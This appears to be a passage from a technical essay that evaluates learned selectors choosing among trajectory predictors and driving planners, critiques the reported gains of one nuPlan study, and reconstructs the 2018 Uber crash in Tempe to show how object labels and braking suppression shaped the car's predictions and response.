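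Regression uses that information, but more accurate predictions of error do not always produce better choices. Suppose GameFormer's error will be 2.8 m and the Transformer's 3.0 m. A selector that predicts 3.0 m for GameFormer and 2.8 m for the Transformer is off by 0.2 m on each, yet it picks the Transformer, which has the larger error. A selector that predicts 4.8 m and 5.0 m is off by 2 m on each, but it correctly picks GameFormer. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument for routers that decide whether to stop or continue to another model.

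### A language model that can override the choice

The full system adds Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model with four billion parameters. It receives a short text description of the scene, classifies what the car is trying to do, estimates the risk, and can replace the selector's choice with another predictor. Lu reports that the model intervenes in 34% of scenes.

The paper gives two versions of the rule for activating the language model. In the main text, it activates when the selector's highest probability for any member is below 0.4, or when the scene contains a trigger such as the start of a left turn. In the appendix, the limit is 0.3 and the triggers are high speed and cut-ins, where another vehicle moves into the lane ahead. With three members, the highest probability is always at least one third, so it can never fall below 0.3. If the appendix is right, only the scene triggers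 activate the language model.

The language model, as tested, is also too slow to use in a moving car. Lu ran it in advance and stored the results, and warns that running it live could take seconds. A two-second delay would use up half of a four-second prediction.

### Why most designs gained little

Lu tested simpler versions of the selector on the same three predictors. The errors in the last column are calculated from the reported shares and the 0.464 m gap.

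| Selector | Features | Share of the oracle gap recovered | Implied average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Geometric | 2.1% | 2.83 m |
| Regression | Meta-features | −2.5% | 2.85 m |
| Classification | Meta-features | 41.8% | 2.64 m |
| Ranking | Meta-features | 49.6% | 2.60 m |
| Ranking with language model | Meta-features and scene description | 57.8% | 2.57 m |

The choice of features mattered more than the training method. With classification, replacing geometric features with meta-features added 39.7 percentage points, while replacing classification with ranking added only 7.8. A selector needs features that predict the difference between the members' errors. Geometric features probably did worse because they describe how difficult a scene is, which tends to affect all the members. For example, a crowded junction might raise GameFormer's error from 2 m to 6 m and the Transformer's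 from 5 m to 11 m, so knowing that the junction is crowded would not be a reason to switch.

An appendix gives results for an earlier version with only two members, the LSTM and GameFormer. GameFormer's average error was 4.455 m and the oracle's was 3.603 m, a gap of 0.852 m. Lu describes ten strategies, but the table lists nine. The last column below gives each share, recalculated from the reported errors.

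| Strategy | Average error | Reported share | Recalculated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds on geometric features | 4.441 m | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Classification on geometric features | about 4.45 m | about 0% | about 0% |
| Modified classification on geometric features | above 4.45 m | below 0% | – |
| Regression on the difference in error | 4.410 m | −5.2% | 5.2% |
| Classification on meta-features | 4.295 m | 18.7% | 18.7% |
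| Predicting each member's 75th-percentile error | 4.358 m | about 14% | 11.4% |
| Predicting each member's 90th-percentile error | 4.415 m | about 15% | 4.6% |
| Ranking on meta-features | 4.224 m | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| Two-stage selector that sometimes skips GameFormer | 4.297 m | 18.5% | 18.5% |

Lu blames regression's poor results on heavy-tailed errors: a few scenes have errors many times larger than usual. When a network is trained to minimise squared error, misjudging one scene by 30 m adds as much to the loss as misjudging 225 scenes by 2 m. Rare extremes then strongly influence training, even though the features may not predict them at all. In the two-member test, the regression was slightly less accurate than predicting the average difference in every scene.

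Classification suffers from class imbalance because GameFormer is the best member in most scenes. A classifier that always chooses GameFormer is right most of the time but recovers none of the gap. The first geometric classifier in the appendix came close to doing this. Designers can give the rarer classes more weight in training, but this encourages switching, which is dangerous when a typical wrong switch adds several metres of error.

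Research in other fields only partly supports Lu's ranking of methods. *Comparing Algorithm Selection Approaches on Black-Box Optimization Problems* (2023) found no drastic differences between regression, classification and pairwise classification when choosing optimisation algorithms, though regression did slightly worse. Regression may therefore have failed so badly in Lu's study because of how driving errors are distributed, or because of how Lu set up the regression.

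*Strategic Evaluation of Planning Strategies for LLM Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) supports the emphasis on features with an experiment in which the information that mattered was whether a strategy could finish in time. A regression selector chose among four planning strategies in 144 scenarios. It never chose the search strategy, although search was best or tied for best in 59 of them, and it did not detectably improve on always using the same default. The researchers then had the selector make predictions only for strategies that would meet the scenario's deadline, and it became far better than the default. But a fixed rule did just as well by using search when its usual 5.5 seconds fit the deadline and the default otherwise.

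### Problems with the reported gain

The claim that the selector closed 57.8% of the gap between GameFormer and the oracle depends on the oracle's error, which Lu says was "estimated from validation logs" in which the selector reached 2.567 m and the same 57.8%. The estimate appears to be circular. Dividing the selector's gain of 0.268 m by 57.8% gives a gap of 0.464 m, and subtracting this from GameFormer's error gives 2.371 m, exactly the figure for the oracle. If Lu obtained the oracle's error this way, it cannot confirm the 57.8%. Lu could have computed the error directly from the members' predictions.

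Other figures conflict. In the two-member test, regression has a lower error than GameFormer but a negative share of −5.2%, which cannot both be right. The share for the 90th-percentile strategy is about three times what its error implies. The ranking selector's share with three members is 49.6% in the results but 27.0% in the discussion, which is the figure from the two-member test. The language model added 8.2 percentage points if 49.6% is right, and 30.8 if 27.0% is.

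Lu also tuned and scored the selector on the same 1,287 scenes. Lu stopped training when the share recovered on those scenes was highest, and used them to set the confidence limit for the language model. If the share fluctuates from one round of training to the next, its highest value may partly reflect luck, so the selector would probably do somewhat worse on new scenes. A fair test would use one set of scenes for all these choices and another for the reported results.

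Lu reports a probability of less than one in 100,000 that the gain over GameFormer would arise by chance if there were no real difference. This figure comes from five runs with different random seeds but the same scenes, so it shows that the gain hardly depends on the seed but cannot show whether it would hold in other scenes.

The most striking gains come from 99 high-risk scenes, which Lu identified with a language model and in which GameFormer was known to fail.

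| Type of scene | GameFormer's error | Selector's error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 21.51 m | 8.52 m | 12.99 m |
| Cut-in | 18.89 m | 10.41 m | 8.48 m |
| High speed | 19.55 m | 1.04 m | 18.51 m |
| Occlusion (a blocked view) | 24.23 m | 11.39 m | 12.84 m |

Choosing scenes because GameFormer failed on them makes almost any alternative look good. The Transformer's average error over all scenes is 7.07 m, so using it in all 99 of these scenes might also have beaten GameFormer easily. Lu doesn't report the other predictors' errors on these scenes, so we can't tell how much of the improvement required a selector. The sample also excludes the scenes where GameFormer does well and switching away from it would cause harm.

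The reductions are also too large to fit the overall results. If all 99 scenes belong to the four types and their average reduction is only 8.48 m, the smallest in the table, they alone would contribute 0.65 m to the average gain over all 1,287 scenes. That is more than twice the selector's reported overall gain of 0.268 m, and more than the oracle gap of 0.464 m.

The selector's overall gain could still be as small as reported if it did worse than GameFormer in the other 1,188 scenes, by at least 0.42 m on average. Losses in those scenes can't explain the reported oracle gap, because the oracle never does worse than GameFormer or the selector in any scene. The gap must therefore be at least as large as the selector's gain on the 99 scenes, averaged over all scenes. Either some of the figures are wrong, or the two sets of results come from different scenes, model versions or ways of measuring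 error. If the true gap is at least 0.65 m, the selector's gain of 0.268 m is at most 41% of it.

### Closeness to the human path and quality of driving

Even a correct final displacement error would measure only how closely a prediction matches what the human driver did. This is an open-loop test, in which the predictor's output doesn't change the recording. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car, and its mistakes affect what happens next.

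Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners in opposite orders. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared a simple car-following rule with a small neural network on nuPlan. In open loop, the rule scored 38 out of 100 and the network 86. In closed loop with reacting traffic, the rule scored 77 and the network 54. In one scene, the rule chose a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its open-loop score, but it stayed safely on the road. The network predicted the human's lane correctly, but when it drove, its small errors accumulated until the car left the road. Karnchanachari and colleagues found a similar reversal, but note that the simulated traffic follows nearly the same rule, which may give that rule an unfair advantage.

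Recent planners show the same problem. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested 16 hand-written planners that all used the perception of one learned driving model. The planner closest to the human path had an average error of 0.735 m on recorded scenes and scored 34.9 out of 100 when driving in a photorealistic simulator. Another planner had a larger error of 0.871 m but scored 41.8. A selector trained to minimise distance from the human path would tend to favour the first planner, although the second drove better.

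Lu's ranking selector learns from this kind of comparison, since the better member of each training pair is the one that ended closer to the human driver. The simulation offered as further support is also open-loop, and its detailed result covers a single left turn. In that turn, the selector switched to the Transformer and reduced the error by about 10%, from 18.17 m to 16.37 m. The position predicted four seconds ahead was therefore still more than 16 m from the car's actual position.

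### The risk of suppressing the cautious member

Lu warns in the ethical statement that adding a selector creates a new way to fail. If the selector suppresses the cautious member when that member is needed most, the outcome could be "more severe than those of any single predictor". A selector's average error over many scenes can be worse than every member's, as shown earlier, but its error in a single scene cannot, because it always outputs one member's prediction. A car that changes predictors halfway through a manoeuvre might also follow a path that none of them would have produced alone. Lu scored each scene separately and so could not detect this.

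The study reports the average error and how often the selector used each member, but not how often the selector wrongly suppressed the cautious member or how serious the results were. The roughly 403 switches reduced the total error by about 345 m, but the study does not report how many made the prediction worse. Each switch could have reduced the error by about 0.86 m. The average error would be the same if 350 switches had each reduced the error by 2 m and the other 53 had each increased it by 6.7 m.

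One of the two-member strategies targets large errors by predicting each member's 90th-percentile error instead of its typical error. The member should exceed that level only 10% of the time in similar scenes. Lu judged the strategy by its 95th-percentile error, the level exceeded in the worst 5% of scenes. This fell 3.5%, from 16.47 m with GameFormer alone to 15.89 m, while the average error barely changed. Lu calls this strategy the best for limiting extreme errors, but the table gives no 95th-percentile figure for any other selector, including the ranking selector, which had a lower average error. A selector could also lower the 95th-percentile error while making the very worst errors larger, because the measure shows only where the worst 5% begin.

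Counting both the scenes the selector improved and the scenes it made worse would have been more informative. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* describes a robotics experiment in which one component predicted whether the robot's default action would fail and another chose the replacement. The researchers ran each episode three times with this selector and three times without it. In 62 episodes the default failed every time and the selector succeeded every time, while in 26 the reverse happened. The selector helped overall, but these counts also show how often it turned success into failure. Lu could have made a similar count from the stored predictions by comparing the chosen predictor's error with GameFormer's in every scene.

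The count would matter most for the LSTM, which Lu describes as a safety fallback. The selector uses the LSTM in only about 77 scenes, and the LSTM's dropout feature is the one that carries almost no information. Without a useful measure of the LSTM's confidence, a selector has less evidence for deciding when to fall back on it.

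## Driving routers that beat their members, and the conditions they need

Lu's figures contradict each other, so it is hard to tell how much the nuPlan selector gained. Other driving selectors have beaten each of their members in tests that are easier to interpret. An early example is Li and colleagues' selector, described earlier, which chooses between a neural network and a simple physics rule.

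### Choosing between a network and a physics rule

The errors given earlier for this selector came from training on Waymo and testing on Argoverse. Li and colleagues also trained it on Argoverse and tested it on Waymo. The table gives both sets of results, measured the same way.

| Method | Trained on Waymo, tested on Argoverse | Trained on Argoverse, tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 6.85 m | 5.03 m |
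| Physics rule (needs no training) | 3.27 m | 6.57 m |
| Learned selector | 3.05 m | 4.41 m |
| Switch based on disagreement | 4.19 m | 6.15 m |
| Network trained on the test collection | 0.41 m | 0.75 m |

The rule has less than half the network's error on Argoverse, but the network is more accurate on Waymo, where vehicles probably turn more often. The learned selector beat the better member on both datasets, by 0.22 m (7%) on Argoverse and 0.62 m (12%) on Waymo. It still beat the better member when Wayformer, another leading design, replaced the network.

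Li and colleagues report a 56% improvement on Argoverse, measured against the network alone. Most of that gain comes from having the rule available, since using it in every scene would already have reduced the error by 52%. The selector is still far less accurate than a network trained on the right data, because in many scenes both of its options are poor.

Any selector with one strong member risks learning to choose that member every time. On familiar Waymo scenes, the finished network has an error of 0.75 m and the rule 6.57 m, so a selector trained only on the finished network's predictions would almost always find the network more accurate. Training the selector and the network together, over 30 passes through the data, avoids this because the network was often less accurate than the rule in the early passes.

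This assumes that the mistakes of a half-trained network resemble those of a finished network on unfamiliar roads. The test results suggest that they are similar enough to be useful. But the paper doesn't compare its selector with one trained only on the finished network's predictions, so we don't know how much training on the early mistakes helped.

### Why disagreement between networks is a poor signal

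The disagreement switch uses three copies of the network, trained on the same data from different random starting values. When their predictions vary by more than a set threshold, the system uses the physics rule instead. In both tests, this did worse than always using the better member. Choosing the rule at random in three-quarters of cases would have done about as well as the switch, with errors of roughly 4.2 m and 6.2 m. Li and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a noisy measure of the network's reliability, though they report results for only one version of the switch.

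Networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. Suppose all three copies were trained on data from roads where traffic keeps right. In a country where traffic keeps left, all three might predict that a turning vehicle will enter the right-hand lane. They would agree closely, so the system would not switch to the rule.

When the correct answers contain no noise, a network's expected squared error has two parts. Variance comes from differences in the training data and random starting values, and bias is what remains after averaging over them. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms, explains that copies of a network trained on the same data reveal some of the variance but none of the bias, because every copy has the same bias.

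The shared error can be large. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) trained ten networks on the same 85 simulated impacts of a car's bumper beam and tested them on five others. If the spread of the networks' predictions reliably indicated their error, the true displacement would fall within two standard deviations of their average prediction about 95% of the time. It did so 42% of the time on average and 5% in the worst case.

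Disagreement can even fall as errors grow. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested three networks that predict how a block moves when a robot pushes it. When they made the simulated floor slippery, prediction error rose to 2.79 times its previous level, while disagreement among the networks fell to 0.77 times its previous level. A change in lighting, which did not affect the block's motion, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The networks made little use of how the block had responded to earlier pushes, which was the only evidence that the floor had changed. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more varied set of networks would help unless the networks learned to use that evidence.

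Disagreement predicts error better on familiar data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), which also tested networks that predict the results of actions, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 in situations typical of the task, where 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the errors perfectly. When the actions were random, the correlation was 0.03, too close to zero to show any relationship. Disagreement was therefore least informative in unfamiliar situations, where a fallback is most useful.

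The learned selector avoids part of this problem because it was trained on actual errors. It scores each proposed path against the scene, so it could reject a path that doesn't fit the road even if every copy of the network proposed it. It can still share the network's blind spots, since both learned from the same recordings and use the same type of scene encoder.

### The cost on familiar roads

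When Li and colleagues tested the selector only on familiar data, it did slightly worse than the network alone. They attribute this to imperfect choices and to a general trade-off between accuracy on familiar data and on new data. Even a few wrong choices are enough to make the selector worse than the network, because the rule's predictions on familiar Waymo scenes are on average 5.82 m worse than the network's. Switching to the rule therefore rarely helps, and a wrong switch adds a large error.

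Suppose the rule is better in 300 of 10,000 familiar scenes, by 0.5 m on average. A selector that switched to the rule in all 300 would reduce the total error by 150 m. To match the overall averages, the rule must be about 6 m worse in the other 9,700 scenes, so typical wrong switches in just 25 of them, or about 0.26%, would cancel the whole gain. The selector may be able to tolerate more wrong switches if they happen mostly on straight roads, where the two predictions are close.

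On unfamiliar data, the rule beats the network much more often, so the same tendency to switch becomes useful. Li and colleagues mixed familiar and unfamiliar scenes in varying proportions, and the gain over the network rose steadily with the unfamiliar share. If the selector adds 0.02 m of error per familiar scene and removes 3.81 m per unfamiliar one, the reduction measured on Argoverse, it lowers average error once more than about one scene in 190 is unfamiliar. The 0.02 m figure is illustrative, because the paper describes the loss on familiar scenes as slight without giving it in metres.

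The second figure may be unusually high, because other studies found that networks lose much less accuracy when tested on a collection they weren't trained on. *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (Yao, Goehring and Reichardt, 2025) converted Waymo and Argoverse 2, a newer version of Argoverse, to the same format and length of recorded history. One network trained on Waymo had an average error of 0.34 m on Waymo and 0.70 m on Argoverse 2. For the type of network that Li and colleagues mainly used, *RetroMotion* (2025) lists a final-position error of 3.14 m when trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, compared with 12.88 m in Li and colleagues' test. In *UniTraj* (2024), which also put the collections into a common format, a network of this type scored 75% worse on Argoverse 2 when trained on Waymo than when trained on Argoverse 2.

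These tests used a different version of Argoverse, and Yao and colleagues predicted only 4.1 seconds ahead, so the errors are not directly comparable. But the errors suggest that the rule would beat the network less often if the network handled the change of data better. If the network's error is only 0.70 m, even a perfect selector can't reduce it by more than 0.70 m per scene.

The rule's accuracy also depends on the recordings used to test it. *Argoverse 2* (2023) reports that on the original Argoverse, assuming constant velocity gave smaller errors than a method that looked up similar past trajectories and used the road map. The assumption did particularly badly on Argoverse 2 because the designers had favoured scenes with more complicated movement. The original Argoverse therefore suited Li and colleagues' fallback.

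### Training on the outcome of every member

A more recent selector chooses how a car should plan its own movement. Huang, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMoT*, built a driving system with three ways of producing a three-second plan, which they call pathways:

- Direct action plans from camera and laser measurements, and takes about 39 milliseconds.
- Language reasoning adds a vision-language model that interprets the scene, and takes about 158 milliseconds.
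- World prediction uses the language model as well as a network that predicts how the surrounding scene will change, and takes about 176 milliseconds.

The selector chooses again every 0.2 seconds of simulated time. To train it, Huang and colleagues recorded drives in a simulator, then generated four plans from every pathway for each recorded moment and scored each plan against what happened next in the recording. The selector could therefore learn what all three pathways would have achieved at each moment, whereas a log of ordinary driving would show only the result of the plan the car followed.

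The reward for a pathway is

reward = change in driving score − 2 × distance from the expert's path − 1.5 × computing time

The driving score rises with progress along the route and falls with collisions, missed traffic lights and other violations. The distance is in metres, capped at 3, and the time is in seconds. The score change and the distance are averages over the four plans. A plan that stays 1 m further from the expert's path therefore loses 2 points, while the extra time that world prediction takes over direct action subtracts only about 0.2 points.

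The training also penalizes a wrong choice more when it loses more reward. The selector first decides whether to use direct action or one of the slower pathways. If direct action would earn 3 points less than the alternative and the selector gives it a 40% probability, the training loss is 40% of 3, or 1.2. If the difference were 0.1 points, the loss would be 0.04. Training for the choice between the two slower pathways also gives more weight to moments when their rewards differ greatly. This approach is closer to the break-even rule than the nuPlan selector's ranking loss, which treats small and large differences alike.

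This scoring is open-loop, so other road users in the recording can't react to a new plan. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested the finished selector in closed loop, on 220 simulated routes from the Bench2Drive benchmark not used for training.

| Method | Average driving score | Routes with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Always direct action | 86.37 | 153 |
| Always language reasoning | 86.68 | 150 |
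| Always world prediction | 87.91 | 153 |
| Learned selector | 89.70 | 162 |

The selector beat every pathway used alone on both measures, leading the best of them by 1.79 points and nine routes. But it scored lower than language reasoning in emergency braking (92.30 against 93.00) and lower than every pathway in giving way (84.80 against 84.90). Its advantage was clearest in merging, where it scored perfectly on 56 of 80 routes and the best pathways each did so on 51.

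The evidence that the selector beats world prediction is weaker than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues ran the test with one random seed, so the selector's nine extra successful routes could be partly luck. The paper doesn't report how many routes only the selector succeeded on, or how many only world prediction did. Counts of nine and zero would be strong evidence for the selector, but counts of 24 and 15 could easily arise by chance.

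On 41 routes kept out of training, the selector's average reward was about 1.2 points higher than that of direct action, with a 95% interval well above zero. Its advantage over world prediction was only 0.11 points when computing time had little weight, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.23. When computing time had more weight, the advantage was 0.14 points, with an interval just above zero.

The selector would save time even if it only matched world prediction. In the full system it used direct action for 55% of plans, so a plan took 99 milliseconds on average instead of 176. The full system, which also includes an agent that can call on special-purpose driving tools, such as one for getting past a blocked lane, achieved a perfect score on 188 routes. The agent and its tools therefore added 26 perfect routes, compared with nine from selecting among the pathways.

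*STEER* (2026) used a similar method to train a driving model that can either produce a path directly or reason in words first. When the model was unsure which to do, the researchers made it try both on the same scene and rewarded its choice according to the difference in results. The model picked the better option in 81.1% of scenes with both techniques and 69.3% with neither. The finished system scored 91.2 out of 100, compared with 89.9 when it never reasoned and 90.8 when it always did.

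That is a gain of 0.4 points over the better fixed choice. The model's reported average shortfall from the oracle was 0.018. If that figure is on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall was about 1.8 points, and the selector closed roughly 18% of the gap between the better fixed choice and the oracle. It was right in four scenes out of five but closed so little of the gap because always reasoning was already a strong choice. It also took 5.1 seconds per scene on the hardware tested, which is far too slow for driving.

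### Conditions for success

These selectors succeeded with members that were good at different things. In AgentMoT, direct action scored highest of the three pathways in overtaking, language reasoning in emergency braking, and world prediction in merging. Selection can't help where the members share a weakness. Huang and colleagues found 61 training routes on which at least one pathway had failed, and all three had failed at least once on 32 of them.

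A router also benefits when a wrong choice worsens the result only slightly. The three pathways' driving scores are so close that picking one at random for each route would lower the average score by less than one point compared with always using the best. On Argoverse, choosing at random between the network and the rule would raise the error by 1.8 m, or 55%, compared with using the rule alone. Li and colleagues' selector therefore had to make much better choices to beat its best member.

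All three selectors learned by comparing their members on the same scenes. This is easy when the members predict the paths of other vehicles, because the path a vehicle actually takes shows how accurate every prediction was, including those the system did not use. In *Online Aggregation of Trajectory Predictors*, Tong, Sharma and colleagues (2025) combined three networks, trained in Boston, Singapore and Las Vegas, with a rule-based predictor, and used vehicles' observed paths to keep adjusting each predictor's weight during deployment. In places new to the networks, the combination did as well as or better than any single predictor. It mixes the predictors' probabilities for different paths rather than averaging the paths, so it can keep left and right turns as separate possibilities. Planners are harder to compare this way, because a car can follow only one plan and the results of the others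 have to come from simulation or replay.

Besides comparing all the outcomes, a router needs information beforehand that indicates which member will do best. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, none of eight selection methods beat the best fixed planner in regions new to all four planners, and six did significantly worse. One selector told the four training regions apart perfectly but sent most scenes in the new regions to the wrong planner. Its average sideways error there was 25.6 m, compared with 13.7 m for the best fixed planner. The researchers also tried to predict the best planner from features of the new scenes, but did no better than always choosing the planner that was most often best.

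Another selector in the study learned directly from the planners' errors, much as AgentMoT's did. When tested in one of the new regions, it chose the best fixed planner almost every time and had an error of 32.3 m, compared with 31.9 m for that planner alone. It hadn't learned when switching would help, but it switched too rarely to do much harm. Retraining the planners on 20 scenes from one new region helped far more, reducing the average error across the new regions from 12.4 m to 6.9 m on comparable scenes. These are open-loop errors, so they don't show that the retrained planners would drive better.

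## The 2018 Tempe crash, where an object's label chose its path prediction

In the driving experiments described so far, a wrong choice could only worsen a score. On the night of March 18, 2018, an automated test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

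The car's automated driving system labelled each object it detected, and the label determined how it predicted the object's path. In the six seconds before the crash, it changed the woman's label repeatedly and never predicted that she would walk across the car's lane. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed those seconds from the car's data in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

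### How a label led to a prediction

The system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or, if unknown, "other". Most labels came with a goal, the direction such an object would normally travel. For example, the system usually gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It combined this goal with the object's tracking history, its previously detected positions, to generate possible paths.

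The system assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because Uber had not designed it to account for jaywalking. It could still predict from a pedestrian's observed movement that she would cross, but only while it kept labelling her a pedestrian.

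Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using the object's tracking history. It based the new prediction on the object's current position and the new label's goal, if the label had one.

The label therefore worked much like a hard selector, with a different prediction rule for each label. An important difference is that when the label changed in Uber's system, the new rule had only the object's current position to work from. Lu's selector gave all three of its predictors the same two seconds of recorded movement, so switching between them lost no information about the past.

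### The last 5.6 seconds

When radar first detected the woman, the car was about 107 m away and travelling at 44 mph, or about 20 m/s. She was walking from the car's left to its right. The NTSB timeline gives these steps:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's way | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's way | None |
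| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's way | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Finds that steering around her is no longer possible, and suppresses braking |
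| 0.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car had slowed slightly before the emergency, but only because its route turned right at the next junction. It hit her at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

A wrong label could mislead the rest of the system. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to pass the woman on the right because the system predicted that she would stand still, but she was walking to the right. At 1.2 seconds, the system finally predicted a collision, but for the wrong reason. It had labelled her a bicycle, and because she was now in the car's lane, it predicted that she would travel along that lane rather than across it.

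### No suitable label, and no memory

The system switched between labels, but none of the ones it chose could have led to a correct prediction. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay still. Only the pedestrian label allowed for a crossing, and the system never chose it.

Uber could have foreseen the problem. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its training prepared operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered them.

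A tracker could have predicted the woman's path from her earlier positions, without using her label. She was about 3 m from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact and had just entered the lane to the car's left at 3.9 seconds. Given the lane widths, she was walking at roughly 1.75 m/s. If the tracker had assumed at 3.9 seconds that she would keep this speed and direction, it could have predicted that she would be about 2.7 m into the car's 4.1 m lane when the car arrived. This rough calculation relies on approximate positions and uses the same simple physics rule as Li and colleagues' fallback.

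Losing the history was probably only part of the problem. The system kept the bicycle label from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, long enough for the woman to move almost 2 m sideways, but still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The goal associated with the label apparently outweighed the movement the system had just observed, so a longer history might not have been enough without a change in how the system used goals. The NTSB notes that path prediction depended on many other factors, so we can't confirm this explanation from the timeline.

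Other tracking methods keep an object's history when its probable type changes. One is the interacting multiple model filter, which *Variable Dimension IMM and GPB2 Filters for Tracking in Multiple Model Systems* (2026) calls arguably the most widely used filter of its kind. This method runs a separate filter for each type of motion and mixes their estimates of the object's state. When the most likely type of motion changes, the mixture changes too, but the object's estimated position and speed are not erased.

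*The IMPTC Dataset* (2023) applies this method to pedestrians and cyclists, tracking both types of motion at once and giving each a probability. When the researchers also used detections of people to track cyclists, a standard cyclist-tracking score rose from 32.5% to 97.6%.

A path predictor can also use the probabilities of all the labels instead of only the most likely one. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, tested this on driving data from Tokyo:

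| Method | Average position error after 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| One network, given only the most likely label | 1.41 m |
| One network, given all label probabilities | 1.35 m |
| A separate output for each label, mixed by probability | 1.64 m |

Using all the label probabilities helped a little, but mixing separate predictions for each label did worse than using only the most likely label. The benefit of using all the probabilities also depends on how well calibrated they are. Using them made almost no difference in a second dataset, recorded by the ride-hailing company Lyft, where the most likely label averaged a probability above 90% even though labels sometimes changed.

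### Label changes as a warning sign

A vehicle can't turn into a bicycle, so when an object's label changes back and forth, at least some of the labels must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. The label changes were therefore evidence that Uber's system was not reliably identifying the object ahead, but they did not slow the car or alert the operator. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

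Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) cite the Tempe investigation in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* and propose simple automatic checks for such errors, including one for objects that rapidly change class in a video. On other tasks, they tested six checks, such as one for cars that flicker in and out of view. They examined 50 flagged cases for each check, and between 88% and 100% contained a real model error. Some errors were among the model's most confident detections, so a monitor that flagged only low confidence would have missed them.

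Another check, for heart-rhythm readings, flags a classification that changes and then changes back within 30 seconds. A similar check on the lidar labels in Tempe could have raised an alarm about 3.8 seconds before impact, when the label had changed from "other" to "vehicle" and begun alternating. The car was then about 72 m away and, by a rough calculation, could have stopped in about 42 m without exceeding Uber's limits on automatic braking. The check would have needed to recognise the woman as the same object after each change of label, which Uber's path prediction did not do.

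Braking at every label change would cause many false alarms. Ivanovic and colleagues found that 2.1% of road users in the Lyft data changed label while the car was observing them. Replacing each label with the most common one over half a second corrected only 1% to 3% of the changes. In Tempe, this method could not have produced the right label, because the system never assigned it. It might be more practical for the car to slow down gently, and only when the object whose label changed is near its path.

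A stable label can also be wrong. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic-sign recognition, measures instability by the "flip rate", the share of consecutive observations in which a sign's label changes. A system that always gives the same wrong label has a flip rate of zero. If Uber's system had classified the woman as a vehicle throughout, a check for label changes would have missed the error. A limit on rapid switching could have steadied the label without making it correct.

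Monitors that examine a detector's internal signals also raise many false alarms. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, trained one to recognise when a lidar detector had missed an object, a related but different failure. When set to catch 95% of the moments with a missed object, it also raised an alarm in 76% of the moments without one, compared with 82% for a version that processed each moment separately.

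### A fallback that waited for the operator

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. It also let braking increase by at most 5 m/s² per second. If avoiding a predicted collision required exceeding either limit, the system treated the situation as an emergency and began what Uber called action suppression. It held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it added this delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

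After that second, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision by braking within the limits. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. But an emergency was, by definition, a situation where braking within the limits was not enough, and a second later the car would be closer and have to brake even harder, unless the hazard had moved away or the system had misjudged it. The design therefore tended to rule out hard braking in real emergencies.

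In Tempe, suppression lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, while the car travelled about 19 m. Braking immediately within Uber's limits would probably not have prevented the collision, because the braking force would have taken more than a second to build up. By a rough calculation, the car would have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. Suppression made the outcome worse, but the system had been making wrong predictions for more than four seconds before suppression began.

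The operator was the main safeguard during suppression, but the system didn't alert her until a second after suppression began, 0.2 seconds before impact. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

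Such inattention was a predictable weakness of using the operator as the fallback. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and worse at noticing failures when they are rare. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The company recorded operators on video but rarely reviewed the recordings.

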